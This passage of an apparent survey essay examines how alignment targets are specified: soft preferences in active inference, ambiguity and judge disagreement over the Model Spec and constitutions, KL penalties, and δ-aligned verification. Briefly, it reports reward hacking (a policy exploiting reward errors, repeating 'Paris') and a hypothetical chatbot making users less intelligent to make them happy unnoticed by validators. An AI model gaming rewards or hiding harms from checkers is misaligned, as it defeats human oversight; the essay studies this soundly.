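maximise E[h(y)] subject to π(refer | serious) ≥ 0.99

Usefulness on trivial questions can no longer make up for neglecting serious ones, which is close to what Raz's exclusion was meant to achieve. But someone still has to choose the 99% figure and decide which questions are serious. Context-dependent rewards and constraints can represent the exceptions and priorities a developer has thought of, but Hart's argument is about those that nobody has anticipated.

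Alignment researchers often don't specify what kind of standard they are trying to capture. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) distinguishes values, which are broad goals, from norms, which are expectations about conduct in a particular role or setting, and from moral judgements about right and wrong. Concern for health is a value, while sending people with worrying symptoms to a doctor is a norm for someone who gives advice. Dönmez and Falenska collected 281 papers on the social side of alignment from language-processing venues between 2022 and 2025. Annotators labelled what each paper aimed to align a system's behaviour with, and the most common label was "underspecified". They worked from titles and abstracts, so some of these papers may be clearer in the main text. Dönmez and Falenska also read selected papers more closely and again found that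 the underlying norm or value was often unspecified.

### Softness as a spread-out target

*Active inference*, a framework from neuroscience and cognitive science, has a formal definition of a soft preference. It describes an agent that predicts what each possible plan would lead to and compares the prediction with a *preference distribution* P\*, which gives the states it prefers a high probability. One part of the comparison, called risk, is a KL divergence:

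risk = KL(Q‖P\*)

where Q is the predicted distribution over states if the agent follows the plan. The agent also values plans that would teach it something about its surroundings.

Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, explain how matching a preference distribution differs from maximising a reward. Utilities can be turned into a preference distribution by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. If the utility of referring is ln 4 (about 1.39) higher than that of not referring, P\* gives referral a probability of 80%. An agent that maximises utility would then refer every time, while one that matches P\* would refer in 80% of cases.

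*Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) compares *hard* preferences, which put nearly all the probability on one state, with *soft* preferences, which spread it more evenly over two or more. The agents started in the top left corner of a simulated three-by-three grid and had to reach the bottom right one, without knowing at first what their moves would do. Of the 256 plans they could consider, six led to the goal. Some agents had a single preference distribution for the whole journey. Others had a different one for each step, which gave them intermediate goals along a route. Each type had ten agents, and each agent had 200 attempts.

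With intermediate goals, hard preferences worked better. All ten agents reached the corner on every attempt from the eighth onwards, whereas agents with soft preferences still failed occasionally after the main learning period. Without intermediate goals, both types did worse, and soft preferences had a slight advantage. Those agents reached the goal 15.0% of the time, against 14.2% for agents with hard preferences. (The percentages appear to count every step, and the agents could reach the corner only on the last step of an attempt.)

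Torresan and colleagues attribute the advantage partly to how the KL divergence treats uncertainty. Suppose that P\* gives the goal 92% and each of the other eight squares 1%. A plan that is certain to end on a wrong square has a risk of ln 100, about 4.61. A plan that the agent has hardly tried, and that it thinks is equally likely to end on any of the nine squares, has a risk of only 1.91. Agents can therefore favour unfamiliar plans that don't reach the goal, and the researchers suggest that softer preferences limit this mistake. A difference of 0.8 percentage points between groups of ten agents is weak support for any general claim about softness, and results from a nine-square grid may not carry over to a conversation about symptoms.

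The larger problem is that this definition captures only the frequency reading. A spread-out target for the chatbot assigns 80% to referral and 20% to no referral, and the random policy matches it perfectly. The selective policy consists of two hard preferences, one for serious questions and one for trivial ones, and looks soft only when averaged over both. A default rule with exceptions looks soft for the same reason.

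The definition also combines the strength of a preference with its spread. Torresan and colleagues describe hardness as how strongly an agent wants a goal. But a museum might insist on a spread-out distribution, such as an exactly even mix of two kinds of guided tour, while a visitor might only slightly prefer one kind every time.

In the experiment, whether the preferences changed from step to step mattered much more than whether they were soft. The distributions specified what the agents should prefer at each time, but did not depend on any other circumstance. The researchers could write them down because they knew the grid and had chosen a route through it. They note that the preference distribution generally has to be specified in advance, and that specifying it amounts to designing a reward function.

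Sajid and colleagues are more optimistic, because an active inference agent can also learn its preferences from the outcomes it brings about. But a norm is supposed to correct behaviour, and preferences learned this way would adjust to fit the behaviour instead. A chatbot that habitually answered questions about chest pain directly would come to prefer doing so, and its behaviour would then match its preferences while violating the company's instruction.

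## Do written principles settle what a model should do?

A developer who can't turn a norm into a formula can still state it in ordinary language. OpenAI does so in its Model Spec, which it describes as "our formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its similar document a constitution. These texts have to cover a very wide range of conversations, so it matters a lot whether different readers would apply them the same way.

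### How the documents are worded

Guo and Wolfe (2026) write in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* that the Model Spec covers conflicting instructions, risky situations, and default behaviours in areas such as honesty, factuality and style. A chain of command sets the priorities. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, thezvi describes a 2025 version with five levels, plus specific rules for safety and performance. When instructions from two levels conflict, the higher level wins, but the ranking cannot settle a conflict between two principles at the same level.

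Many principles also require judgement. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) quote several from the Model Spec, including "assume best intentions" and "assume an objective point of view". Another passage allows a model to "politely push back" when a request goes against the user's interests "as reasonably inferred from the context". In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) studied rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution, which the company has since replaced. One rule is to choose the response that most encourages "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood".

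These principles are all pointwise preferences, and none specifies what proportion of outputs should show a given behaviour. Calling a behaviour a default doesn't specify how often exceptions should occur.

Training determines the proportions of acceptable replies. In *constitutional AI*, the method for which Anthropic wrote its early principles, a model criticises and revises its own replies using a randomly drawn principle. A model then compares pairs of replies and picks the one that better fits another randomly drawn principle. Developers use these choices for reinforcement learning. If they add the usual KL penalty, the base model and β determine how often each acceptable reply appears, as in RLHF. The judging model determines what the principles mean.

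### Consensus, conflict and indifference

Suppose someone with a headache asks a chatbot for help. The principle "be helpful" may favour a reply that recommends aspirin, while "refer to experts" favours one that recommends a doctor. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call this a *conflict*. They score each principle +1 if it favours the first reply, −1 if it favours the second and 0 if it favours neither. A pair of replies is in conflict if the scores include both +1 and −1. If all the scores are 0, there is *indifference*. Otherwise there is *consensus*, meaning that at least one principle favours one reply and none favours the other.

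When the principles agree, they determine which reply is better. Otherwise, whoever labels the pair has to use *discretion*, a term Buyl and colleagues borrow from legal theory, where it means a judge's freedom to decide what the law leaves open.

GPT-4o judged pairs of replies against 21 principles, one at a time. The pairs came from the test sets of two collections of human comparisons, the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. The principles conflicted on 15% to 20% of pairs, and the other 80% to 85% were cases of consensus or indifference. The 80% to 85% figure overstates how much the principles settle, because in cases of indifference no principle favours either reply. A consensus can also rest on a single principle, if the other 20 favour neither reply.

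Human annotators went against a consensus in 28.9% of such cases in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. PKU-SafeRLHF also has separate judgements of safety, where the rate was 14.0%, and helpfulness, where it was 20.0%.

Buyl and colleagues overstate the case when they call these choices arbitrary. The 21 principles came from a different project, so the annotators weren't disobeying them. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic had largely let its workers rely on their own intuitions about harm. GPT-4o may also have misjudged what a principle favoured. When it acted as an annotator, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, but this mainly shows that it was consistent with its own earlier judgements. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went against the consensus in 9.3% of cases in HH-RLHF and 6.9% in PKU-SafeRLHF.

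Where the principles conflicted, the annotators supplied their own priorities. In HH-RLHF, they most strongly favored rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty, and gave low priority to helpfulness, obedience and protecting free speech. No principle took priority in every conflict, so a strict ranking would not reproduce their choices.

The researchers then ranked the principles by priority for each annotator and counted the pairs of principles whose order differed between people and models. Two unrelated rankings would differ on about half the pairs. Two reward models they trained on these comparisons differed from people on 14% to 21% of pairs, but GPT-4o differed on 35% for HH-RLHF and 25% for PKU-SafeRLHF. Two developers could therefore start from the same principles but train towards different targets because they used different judges.

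### Different readers of the same text

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) defines an *executor* as whatever turns a list of principles into a choice between two replies. It reports that different executors of the same constitution agree only 73% of the time. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) cites this finding.

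Clifford and colleagues had language models infer principles from three collections of comparisons, rather than using a developer's constitution. They selected up to 30 principles for each constitution and tested two methods of applying it to pairs of replies. In the first, a model voted on each pair under each principle, or said that the principle did not apply, and the reply with the majority of votes was chosen. In the second, a language model read the constitution and chose directly. Across 18 combinations of data set and model, the two methods made the same choice 73.4% of the time on average.

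A majority vote across written principles and a language model applying the same principles can select different replies. Suppose "be concise", "be friendly" and "use clear formatting" favour reply A, while "be accurate" favours reply B. The majority vote selects A, but a language model may select B by giving accuracy more weight, even though the list doesn't rank the principles.

The 73.4% is hard to apply to published specifications, because nobody proposes to carry out the Model Spec by counting votes. The inferred constitutions were also poor summaries of the data. The language model matched the original human choices 64.5% of the time and the majority vote 60.7%, when guessing would give 50%. If their mistakes had been independent, the two would have agreed in only

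0.645 × 0.607 + 0.355 × 0.393 ≈ 53%

of cases, so they agreed much more often than their accuracy alone would imply.

Clifford and colleagues separately tested whether different models apply a single principle the same way. When two models both judged a principle applicable, they chose the same reply about 72% of the time. But when one model judged the same pairs of replies twice, its choices matched only 80.5% of the time. So about 20 of the 28 percentage points of disagreement would have occurred without changing the model.

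Zhang and colleagues tested a real specification by having language models write requests that forced a choice between two values from a list of 3,307. One request asks for a paragraph promising a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50%, with no caveats. Twelve models from four developers answered more than 300,000 requests. On over 70,000 of them, the models' answers differed substantially in how much they favoured one of the values.

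The researchers then had three models, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec. They counted an answer as a failure if at least two judges considered it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| Sample of 1,000 requests | All five answers pass | All five answers fail |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn from all requests | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI models disagree strongly | 17.9% | 5.1% |

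Zhang and colleagues argue that when very different answers all fail, the specification itself may be at fault. In one of their examples, fulfilling a possibly dangerous research request violates the safety principles, and refusing it violates "assume best intentions". But all five models might also have answered badly, so the 5.1% does not directly measure contradictions in the text. The first row is evidence that the Model Spec gives usable guidance even for requests designed to be difficult.

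The judges themselves agreed less. Over 5,000 answers, two judges agreed between 67.5% and 76.8% of the time, depending on the pair, for an average of about 72%. They flagged 40% of answers on average, so independent judges flagging at that rate would agree 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of the time. *Fleiss' kappa* measures how much of the remaining gap the judges closed:

(0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42

A score of 0 would mean the judges agreed no more often than chance, and 1 would mean they agreed completely. In one disputed case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. Two judges who had the full specification disagreed about the answer. One accepted it because everything in it was true, and the other rejected it because the omissions made it inaccurate.

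A specification can leave choices open even when judges agree on how to apply it. When a user asked how to build tools for self-defence, every OpenAI model declined to explain how to make a firearm, but some also suggested other ways to stay safe. The judges considered all the answers compliant, so the specification did not determine which kind of refusal was better, and any mixture of these refusals was an admissible target distribution.

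### Ambiguity as disagreement

He and colleagues turned disagreement into a measure of how ambiguous a rule is. They define a panel of reasonable interpreters, ask each whether a given conversation complies with the rule, and calculate the entropy of the verdicts:

D = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

where P(y) is the share of interpreters who give the verdict y. If nine of twelve interpreters say that a reply complies and three say that it doesn't,

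D = −0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25 ≈ 0.81 bits

A unanimous panel has an entropy of zero, and an even split gives the maximum for two verdicts, 1 bit.

He and colleagues used a panel of five open models to test 56 rules they had adapted from the 2023 constitution. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The rate of disagreement exceeded 85% for the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". This is unsurprising because the conversations came from ordinary chatbot use, and it is hard to say whether a response such as a soup recipe indicates that desire.

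Entropy treats each interpreter's verdict as definite, but people may also be unsure whether a rule covers a case at all. Dong and colleagues account for this by asking each rater both whether a policy permits a case and whether it prohibits it. If the answers are yes and no, the rater's score x is 1. If they are no and yes, it is 0. When a rater says that the policy neither permits nor prohibits the case, x is 0.5. The disagreement for that case is

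d = 4 x̄ (1 − x̄)

where x̄ is the average score, and the ambiguity of the policy is the average of d over all cases. If two of four raters score a case at 1 and two at 0, then x̄ = 0.5 and d = 1. If all four score it at 0.5, d is also 1. The formula splits into two parts that distinguish these situations, one for uncertainty within each rater and one for differences between raters.

The paper calls this measure *DELTA*. It depends on the choice of cases and raters, so it can compare policies only when both are the same. Dong and colleagues wrote 20 university policies on speech and had 30 people rate each against 20 real controversies. A version with simulated cases and raters produced a ranking that had a correlation of 0.48 with the ranking from human ratings. This was better than asking a language model directly how ambiguous each policy was, but the correlation is moderate and comes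 from one subject area.

They also tested the common idea that vague wording helps people with opposing views agree. In four public consultations, ambiguous proposals did not reliably attract more support across opposing groups. In a separate experiment on political statements, people were less likely to agree strongly with the more ambiguous ones, and opponents were no more likely to agree with them. A company that keeps a principle vague to please everyone may therefore gain little from it.

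### Can a principle determine its own application?

In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) argues that some interpretation is unavoidable. He draws on *hermeneutics*, the philosophy of interpretation, and especially on Hans-Georg Gadamer, who held that people always approach a text with assumptions from their own language and history.

A general principle such as "avoid harm" does not specify which features of a conversation matter, how broadly to understand "harm", or how to weigh it against helpfulness. Whoever applies the principle must decide these points in each case, using assumptions that it does not contain. Adding principles does not remove the need for these decisions, because someone still has to work out which principle takes precedence and what to do if none fits, and a rule about precedence would also need interpretation.

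Hart's account of open texture allows for plain cases. Razeghi's claim is broader, but people can agree on how to apply a principle even when it needs interpretation. Competent readers may all apply "no insults" to a string of abuse in the same way, for example. How often they differ is an empirical question, and Razeghi relies on Buyl and colleagues for the claim that principles often fail to settle a case.

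Razeghi also infers a limit on testing with data sets of comparisons, since these contain fixed replies and a deployed model writes its own. If a model responds to unclear medical questions by asking for details 40% of the time, testers can't discover this from a data set without such replies. Buyl and colleagues' results for language models have this limitation because they asked the models to choose between existing replies. A model might choose a cautious reply when offered one but rarely write one.

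### Revision, interpretive rules and precedents

Legal systems have worked with vague rules for centuries without making every one precise. He et al. point out that agencies clarify vague statutes, courts follow earlier rulings, and judges use established methods of interpretation. Developers could likewise rewrite principles that cause disagreement, add examples, and record how they resolved difficult cases. Razeghi recommends writing down reasons that others can review, as judges do in their opinions. These practices might narrow disagreement, but principles would still need interpretation.

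The largest improvements come from rewriting. He and colleagues had a small language model propose new versions of the five rules that caused the most disagreement among twelve interpreters. One method kept whichever revision had the lowest entropy and repeated the process. The other trained the model with a reward for low entropy and for changing few characters. The table gives the average entropy over 5,000 other conversations for the best revisions:

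| Subject of the rule | Original | Entropy | Revision | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture and cruelty | Discourage and oppose | 0.265 | Do not promote or condone | 0.027 |
| Privacy, property and related rights | Respect | 0.345 | Do not infringe | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and expression | Respect | 0.317 | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.051 |
| Threats to humanity | Minimise overall threats | 0.413 | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.033 |
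| Long-term risks to humanity | Minimise | 0.337 | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.016 |

The average would be 0.413 if one of the twelve interpreters dissented in every conversation. An average of 0.033 would correspond to one interpreter dissenting in about 8% of conversations and all twelve agreeing in the rest.

The first revision shows how a rule can become clearer by requiring less. Interpreters could disagree about whether a soup recipe complies with the original, since it doesn't oppose torture, but it clearly complies with the revision because it doesn't promote torture. A rule that every reply satisfies would have zero entropy and no effect. Counting changed characters is a poor safeguard against this, because adding "not" changes only a few characters but reverses a rule's meaning. Seven people therefore checked the revisions, and for each one in the table, most of them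 found no substantial change in meaning.

The twelve interpreters were also less varied than a real panel, because they were all the same model prompted with twelve methods of interpretation. The low entropy shows that this model reached the same verdict under different instructions, but other models or people might still disagree. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent judgements need not match what a rule's author intended.

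Their second remedy leaves the rule unchanged and tells every interpreter how to read it. The twelve methods include a narrow reading that keeps close to the words and a broad reading based on the rule's purpose. The researchers tried all twelve with the panel of five models on the five rules that divided it most. For each rule, entropy was highest or nearly highest when the models were given no method. Many methods helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

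Restricting the set of allowed interpretations can increase entropy, contrary to another argument in the paper. When nine interpreters say that a reply complied and three disagree, the entropy is 0.81 bits. A restriction that removes six of the nine leaves a 3–3 split and raises the entropy to 1 bit. A developer therefore has to test an interpretive method on each rule.

Clifford and colleagues discarded principles that rarely applied or predicted human choices badly, and had a model rewrite borderline ones after showing it cases where they had succeeded and failed. Agreement between the language model and the majority vote rose from 73.4% to 78.4%. Agreement between different models on what a principle favoured barely changed, from 72.2% to 73.0%. The models agreed slightly less often on whether a principle applied. The clearer principles worked better together, but models still interpreted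 them differently.

Dong and colleagues cite a study by Chen and Zhang in which added context made individuals less uncertain and deliberation reduced disagreement between people. They also cite a study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski in which people judged whether one sentence follows from another, and some disagreement remained even after they received more context.

Precedents have been tested less directly, since none of these experiments compares judges who have a body of earlier decisions with judges who don't. The Model Spec already contains worked examples, and one of them shows why a precedent may not settle the next case until someone decides which similarities matter. In it, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write the plan without raising moral concerns. Zhang and colleagues consider this directly analogous to a request for an essay arguing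 that vaccines do more harm than good, which all the OpenAI models refused to write. But a reader could object that the essay would have to defend a false claim, while the business plan can be accurate.

OpenAI can settle that question by adding another example. Guo and Wolfe call the Model Spec a "living document" that changes as the company finds new cases. New examples can clarify the text for cases that have come up, but when OpenAI adds them it makes new decisions as well as explaining earlier ones.

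### Why the verdicts are not a target

A divided panel doesn't supply the missing proportions. Suppose nine of twelve interpreters (75%) think the referral norm requires sending a person with a cough to a doctor. The 75% describes disagreement about what the norm means, and each interpreter may want the same action every time. In that case, if the chatbot made the referral in 75% of its replies, nine interpreters would object to the replies without a referral, and three to the rest. Someone could decide that every interpretation deserves a proportional share of replies, but the verdicts don't justify that decision.

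The percentage also depends on which interpreters are on the panel. He and colleagues chose their twelve methods of interpretation by hand, and a few of them often accounted for most of the variation. Adding four interpreters who agree with the majority would raise the percentage from 75% to 81% without any change in the norm.

For most principles, the verdicts don't form a probability distribution over replies. Interpreters judge each reply separately, so all twelve may accept both a plain refusal and a refusal with safety advice, giving each a 100% approval rate. Dividing these rates by their total would give each reply 50%, but adding a third wording that all twelve accept would reduce each share to a third.

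An instruction's ambiguity doesn't determine how varied the responses to it should be. "Simulate a fair coin" is clear, and interpreters would agree that "heads" and "tails" are both acceptable answers. Their verdicts have zero entropy, but the target distribution has 1 bit. A company that asks for "a proper greeting" may want every letter to be identical, even if interpreters split evenly over whether "Hello" qualifies. In that case, the verdicts have 1 bit of entropy and the target distribution has zero.

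Ordinary training would not preserve the panel's percentages anyway. If the panel's 9–3 split became a 75% preference in the training comparisons, RLHF at a typical β would give the majority's reply nearly all the probability, even though the disagreement would remain in the text.

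## Can alignment do without a target distribution?

Perhaps people struggle to supply a target distribution because alignment doesn't need one, and it seems to be missing only because divergence objectives require it. Someone who asks an app for the shortest route to the station has no opinion on how often she should get the second shortest, and the app's engineers have no reason to ask her. On this view, developers should work out what makes an output good and then train the policy to produce the best one.

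### The case for a single best output

If each output has a fixed reward, the policy's expected reward is a weighted average:

E[r(x)] = Σ π(x) r(x)

A policy's average reward can't exceed the reward of its best reply, so randomising never raises it. If three replies have rewards of 9, 7 and 4, always giving the first scores 9, while giving them 80%, 15% and 5% of the time scores 8.45 on average. A policy that always gives the same output to the same prompt has *zero entropy*. To find the best such policy, developers need to know which reply is best, but not by how much.

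Korbak took the opposite position in a blog post on KL penalties. He wrote that even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and one text was the best, we still wouldn't want a model to produce only that text. In the paper the post is based on, Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is not an adequate formal framework for fine-tuning language models.

One commenter replied that training should often converge to zero entropy in practice, because the best action is not random. Where people want variety, the commenter would include it in the reward, since someone who wants ten diverse samples has no particular reason to think staying close to web text is a good way to get them. Another participant added that collapsing onto a bad output is different from collapsing onto the best one.

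This distinction weakens the evidence in the post. In one example, a model earned a reward of 1 for any text that contained the word "Paris", and training led it to repeat the word as often as possible. The result is clearly not the best possible text about Paris, so the example shows that maximising a crude reward gives bad text. It leaves open whether a good reward would need a spread-out target.

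### What closeness to human text is for

A third commenter doubted that people will ever give reliable feedback on tasks as hard as telling the truth. If the reward contains errors, a policy that maximises it will exploit them, and staying close to existing data limits the damage. Korbak similarly argued in his reply that web text may already roughly match human preferences, in which case the reward model only has to be accurate on similar text. He added that a Bayesian should not trust a reward model blindly.

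*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) explains why the reverse KL suits this purpose. If training raises the probability of an action from 2% to 3%, the KL divergence from the base model is about 0.002. If training raises it from one in a billion to 1%, the divergence is about 0.151, or 68 times as much. Both increases are about one percentage point, so a measure based only on the size of the change would treat them alike. According to the paper, the penalty also rules out the best policies but is a reasonable attempt to avoid catastrophic ones.

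The commenter who favoured zero entropy also wanted a KL penalty, to keep the policy exploring and to stop it changing faster than the reward model could keep up. These are good reasons to include a penalty, but they don't show that the proportions it produces are desirable.

The second defence of closeness applies to models that make predictions. If the chance of rain tomorrow is 70%, a model that simulates weather reports should write "rain" in 70% of them. Always writing "rain" would be right more often than any other policy, but the reports would no longer convey the 70% chance. Korbak thought the disagreement depended on whether one wants a decision-maker or a model of a distribution over texts. He allowed that closeness to the original distribution might have only instrumental value for a decision-maker. A request for "mostly short" answers concerns how an assistant should behave, and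 no fact like the chance of rain determines what share of its answers should be short.

Some training already omits the penalty. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* notes that training has an implied target of the RLHF kind only if the objective includes the penalty, which is not always the case when training on automatically checked rewards. Jacob Hilton, another participant in the discussion, expected that the penalty was often unnecessary if the training algorithm limited how fast the policy changed.

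Leaving out the target distribution doesn't always lead to a single output, either. *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* describes an update rule that adds each word's reward to its initial log-probability and then stops. With rewards of 1 for "wedding" and 0.5 for "party", and equal initial probabilities, the policy would write "wedding" 62% of the time. A developer who sets no target still gets definite proportions, which here depend on the initial probabilities, the scale of the rewards and the update rule.

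### A route, ten ideas and a million characters

The zero-entropy view works well for finding the shortest path through a maze. A model that picks a 10-metre path 90% of the time and a 12-metre path the other 10% averages 10.2 metres, and the extra 0.2 metres has no benefit. If two paths are equally short, any mixture of them is equally good.

A request for ten story ideas calls for variety, but a reward can score the list as a whole:

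R(S) = Σ q(x) − λ Σ s(x, y)

The first sum adds up the quality q of the ideas in the set S. The second adds up the similarity s of every pair, and λ sets how much similarity counts against the list. A zero-entropy policy can earn a high reward by always writing the same list of ten different ideas.

The word "varied" is still vague, because someone has to choose λ, the weight on similarity. Suppose one list has ten heist stories, each with a quality of 8 and a similarity of 0.6 to each of the others. A second list has stories from ten genres, each with a quality of 7 and a similarity of 0.1 to each of the others. Each list has 45 pairs, so the scores are 80 − 27λ and 70 − 4.5λ, and the second list scores higher only if λ is above about 0.44. The choice of similarity measure also matters. If the heists take place in ten different countries and the measure compares settings instead of plots,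 their similarity might also be 0.1, and the heist list would score higher at every λ.

Sometimes the task itself determines the right amount of randomness. Suppose a model believes that method A will solve a problem with probability 60%, and that method B will solve it otherwise. It makes two attempts in parallel, with no information shared between them. If both use A, the chance of success is 60%. If the model independently chooses A with probability 60% for each attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is 76%, the highest possible. With three attempts, the best probability of choosing A falls to 55%. These proportions follow from the beliefs and the number of attempts, so nobody has to state them as preferences. The first commenter accepted that randomness can help in such cases, but preferred to tell the model what it had already tried, so that it would choose B after A failed.

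Suppose a million people separately ask a model to invent a doctor. Each person sees one character. As with other distributional preferences, a fixed reward for each story can't favour an even split between women and men.

The developer could apply a set-level reward G, which depends on the share of women, to all million stories. If G is highest at 50%, she has chosen 50% as the target share. If G is flat from 40% to 60% and lower elsewhere, she has specified an admissible set. Any such reward must either score some shares higher than others or score them all equally.

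A deterministic policy could also produce these shares. It could write a female character for every user with an even account number and a male character for everyone else. Each user would always get the same character, and half of the characters would be women. So the zero-entropy view is right that good behaviour needn't involve chance, but removing chance doesn't determine the proportions.

Defenders of alignment without a target distribution could answer that the reward should depend on who is asking. Suppose users ask for a story about a doctor. If each user has a best character, the overall gender mix is just the result of many individual choices. This works for users who care about the doctor's gender, but many probably don't, and the overall mix may matter more to the developer or the public than to any one user.

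### Allowing a small share of failures

A developer can also specify which outputs are unacceptable and how many of them to tolerate, without choosing proportions for the rest. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020), in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, define an *alignment verifier* R_a, which gives a sequence of events a 1 if it accords with human interests and a 0 if it is catastrophic. A distribution P over sequences is *δ-aligned* if

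P[R_a = 1] ≥ 1 − δ

With δ = 1%, a chatbot's policy meets the definition if its replies pass at least 99% of the time, whatever the mix of acceptable replies. A short reply and a long one count as equally good if both pass.

The paper proves that people can test for this property by sampling. If a policy's true failure rate is above δ, the chance that m independent outputs all pass is below e^(−δm). Checking log(1/ν)/δ outputs therefore keeps the chance of wrongly accepting such a policy to at most ν. With ν = 5%:

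| Tolerated failure rate δ | Outputs to check, all of which must pass | Failures per million outputs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 50,000 |
| 1% | 300 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,996 | 1,000 |
| 0.0001% | about 3 million | 1 |

The theorem concerns a finished policy and requires a simulator in which failures do no harm. It relies on the paper's Human Validator Assumption, that a person who watches a sequence in the simulator can tell whether it is aligned. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give an example where this fails, in which a chatbot trained to make people happy might do so by gradually making them less intelligent. If the simulator does not record intelligence, a person checking its output would see only happier people. The researchers leave the question of when the assumption holds to future work.

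They also point out that, given a verifier, subtracting a very large penalty whenever it returns 0 could make almost any reward safe. But people have only an intuitive idea of R_a, which is hard to express as a computer function. The definition also counts a rude reply and fatal medical advice as one failure each, unless the developer gives them separate limits.

The paper also has a theorem stating that ordinary learning from data is safe, by which it means "non-strategic". The proof uses a verifier that takes the inputs and correct answers but no information about the model's behavior. Such a verifier would pass a chatbot whatever it wrote, so a useful test for language models has to check the replies.

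A verifier cannot check a preference for "mostly adults" from a single story, but it can from a batch. Suppose each story has one character, and the verifier passes a batch of ten stories if at least six of the characters are adults. A policy with 80% adults fails on about 3% of batches, which is acceptable if the developer tolerates a failure rate of 5%, but not if she tolerates only 1%. A policy with 90% adults fails on about 0.2% of batches and meets both limits. The developer no longer has to choose between 80% and 90% as a target, but she does have to choose the batch size, the cutoff and the tolerated failure rate. A policy that gives every reader the same adult character would also pass.

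### Many requirements, each with a limit

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, replace the single verifier with a collection of specific requirements, which they call *proxies*. Each proxy has a loss function ℓ that measures failure, a distribution D of situations in which to measure it, and a threshold τ for the highest acceptable average loss. The aim is to find a model h that minimises the chance of violating a randomly chosen requirement:

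P over (ℓ, D, τ) drawn from T of [ average of ℓ(h, x) over D > τ ]

where T is a distribution over requirements. Their main example is a self-driving car that learns by imitating people. Of two models, one may predict ordinary driving slightly better but handle rare hazards much worse, and still have the lower average imitation loss because hazards are rare. With a separate limit for hazards, better driving on empty roads can't make up for hitting something.

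The method also suits some vague distributional preferences. The company that wants "mostly short answers", and accepts anything from 60% to 95%, must set two requirements. The first gives every long answer a loss of 1 and has a threshold of 0.40, while the second gives every short answer a loss of 1 and has a threshold of 0.95. As with the distance to the nearest admissible target, every share of short answers within the range counts as equally good, and the base model and the training method determine the share that results.

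The paper contains theorems but no experiments. Some of the theorems show how to test whether success on the training requirements extends to new ones drawn from T. For example, a tester might want to rule out a model that misses more than 5% of requirements by more than 0.1, where losses run from 0 to 1. The tester can draw 120 new requirements, test the model on each with 35 examples, and accept it only if it passes all 120. A model that falls short of the standard would be accepted at most 5% of the time. A good model may fail by chance if its true loss is close to a threshold.

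Estimating the size of the gap between training and new requirements takes more data. The simpler of two methods uses 3,506 new requirements and 70,120 examples to get within 0.1 of the true gap with 95% confidence. Halving the error multiplies the number of examples by about eight with this method and by about four with the second. The paper proves that no method can improve on the second method by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

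A further theorem covers *proxy-boosting*, which trains a model on a weighted average of the requirements, increases the weights of those it violates, and repeats. It returns the whole series of models and picks one at random for each use. This mixture satisfies all the training requirements on average if some model could satisfy every requirement with room to spare and each round of training comes close enough to the best result for its weights. An individual model in the series may still violate some requirements. For 100 requirements, a margin of 0.1 after training error and 95% confidence, the theorem gives about 24,400 rounds as sufficient. Nobody could train that many large models, though far fewer might be enough in practice.

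The training guarantee covers only the requirements used in training. The main open question, according to the paper, is when success on those requirements will carry over to others. The tests can detect a failure to carry over, but only for requirements that T might produce. If nobody thought to include child safety, a model could pass every test and still be unsafe for children.

T is itself a distribution that someone has to supply. Suppose it contains one requirement about medical emergencies and 19 about formatting, all equally likely. A model that fails only the emergency requirement violates 5% of the requirements. If the developer replaces that requirement with ten slightly different versions of it, the same model violates 10 of 29, or about 34%. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that the probabilities in T determine how much each requirement matters. They suggest that an AI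 agent could propose requirements and thresholds, but the agent might have the same blind spots as the model under test.

These missing numbers cause less trouble than a missing target distribution in one respect. A model that meets every requirement has a violation rate of zero, whatever weights T gives the requirements. The weights matter when requirements conflict, when a model meets only some of them, or when testers have to choose which to sample. Thresholds can also be loose, because they only have to rule out what is clearly wrong, as a deliberately wide admissible range does.

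### Do human values define a target at all?

Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* that human values do not define a unique, static target for alignment. He separates three problems. The *normative* problem is that people's values differ and conflict, so somebody has to decide which should count. He cites Eckersley, who uses impossibility results about collective choice to show that no single objective can satisfy every reasonable demand. The *epistemic* problem is that people's behaviour is incomplete evidence of what they want, and the effects of an action may depend on unknown facts. For example, a harmless project to improve a medicine might become dangerous if a new pathogen turned out to rely on a similar protein interaction. The *dynamic* problem is that values change, partly because of the AI systems people use.

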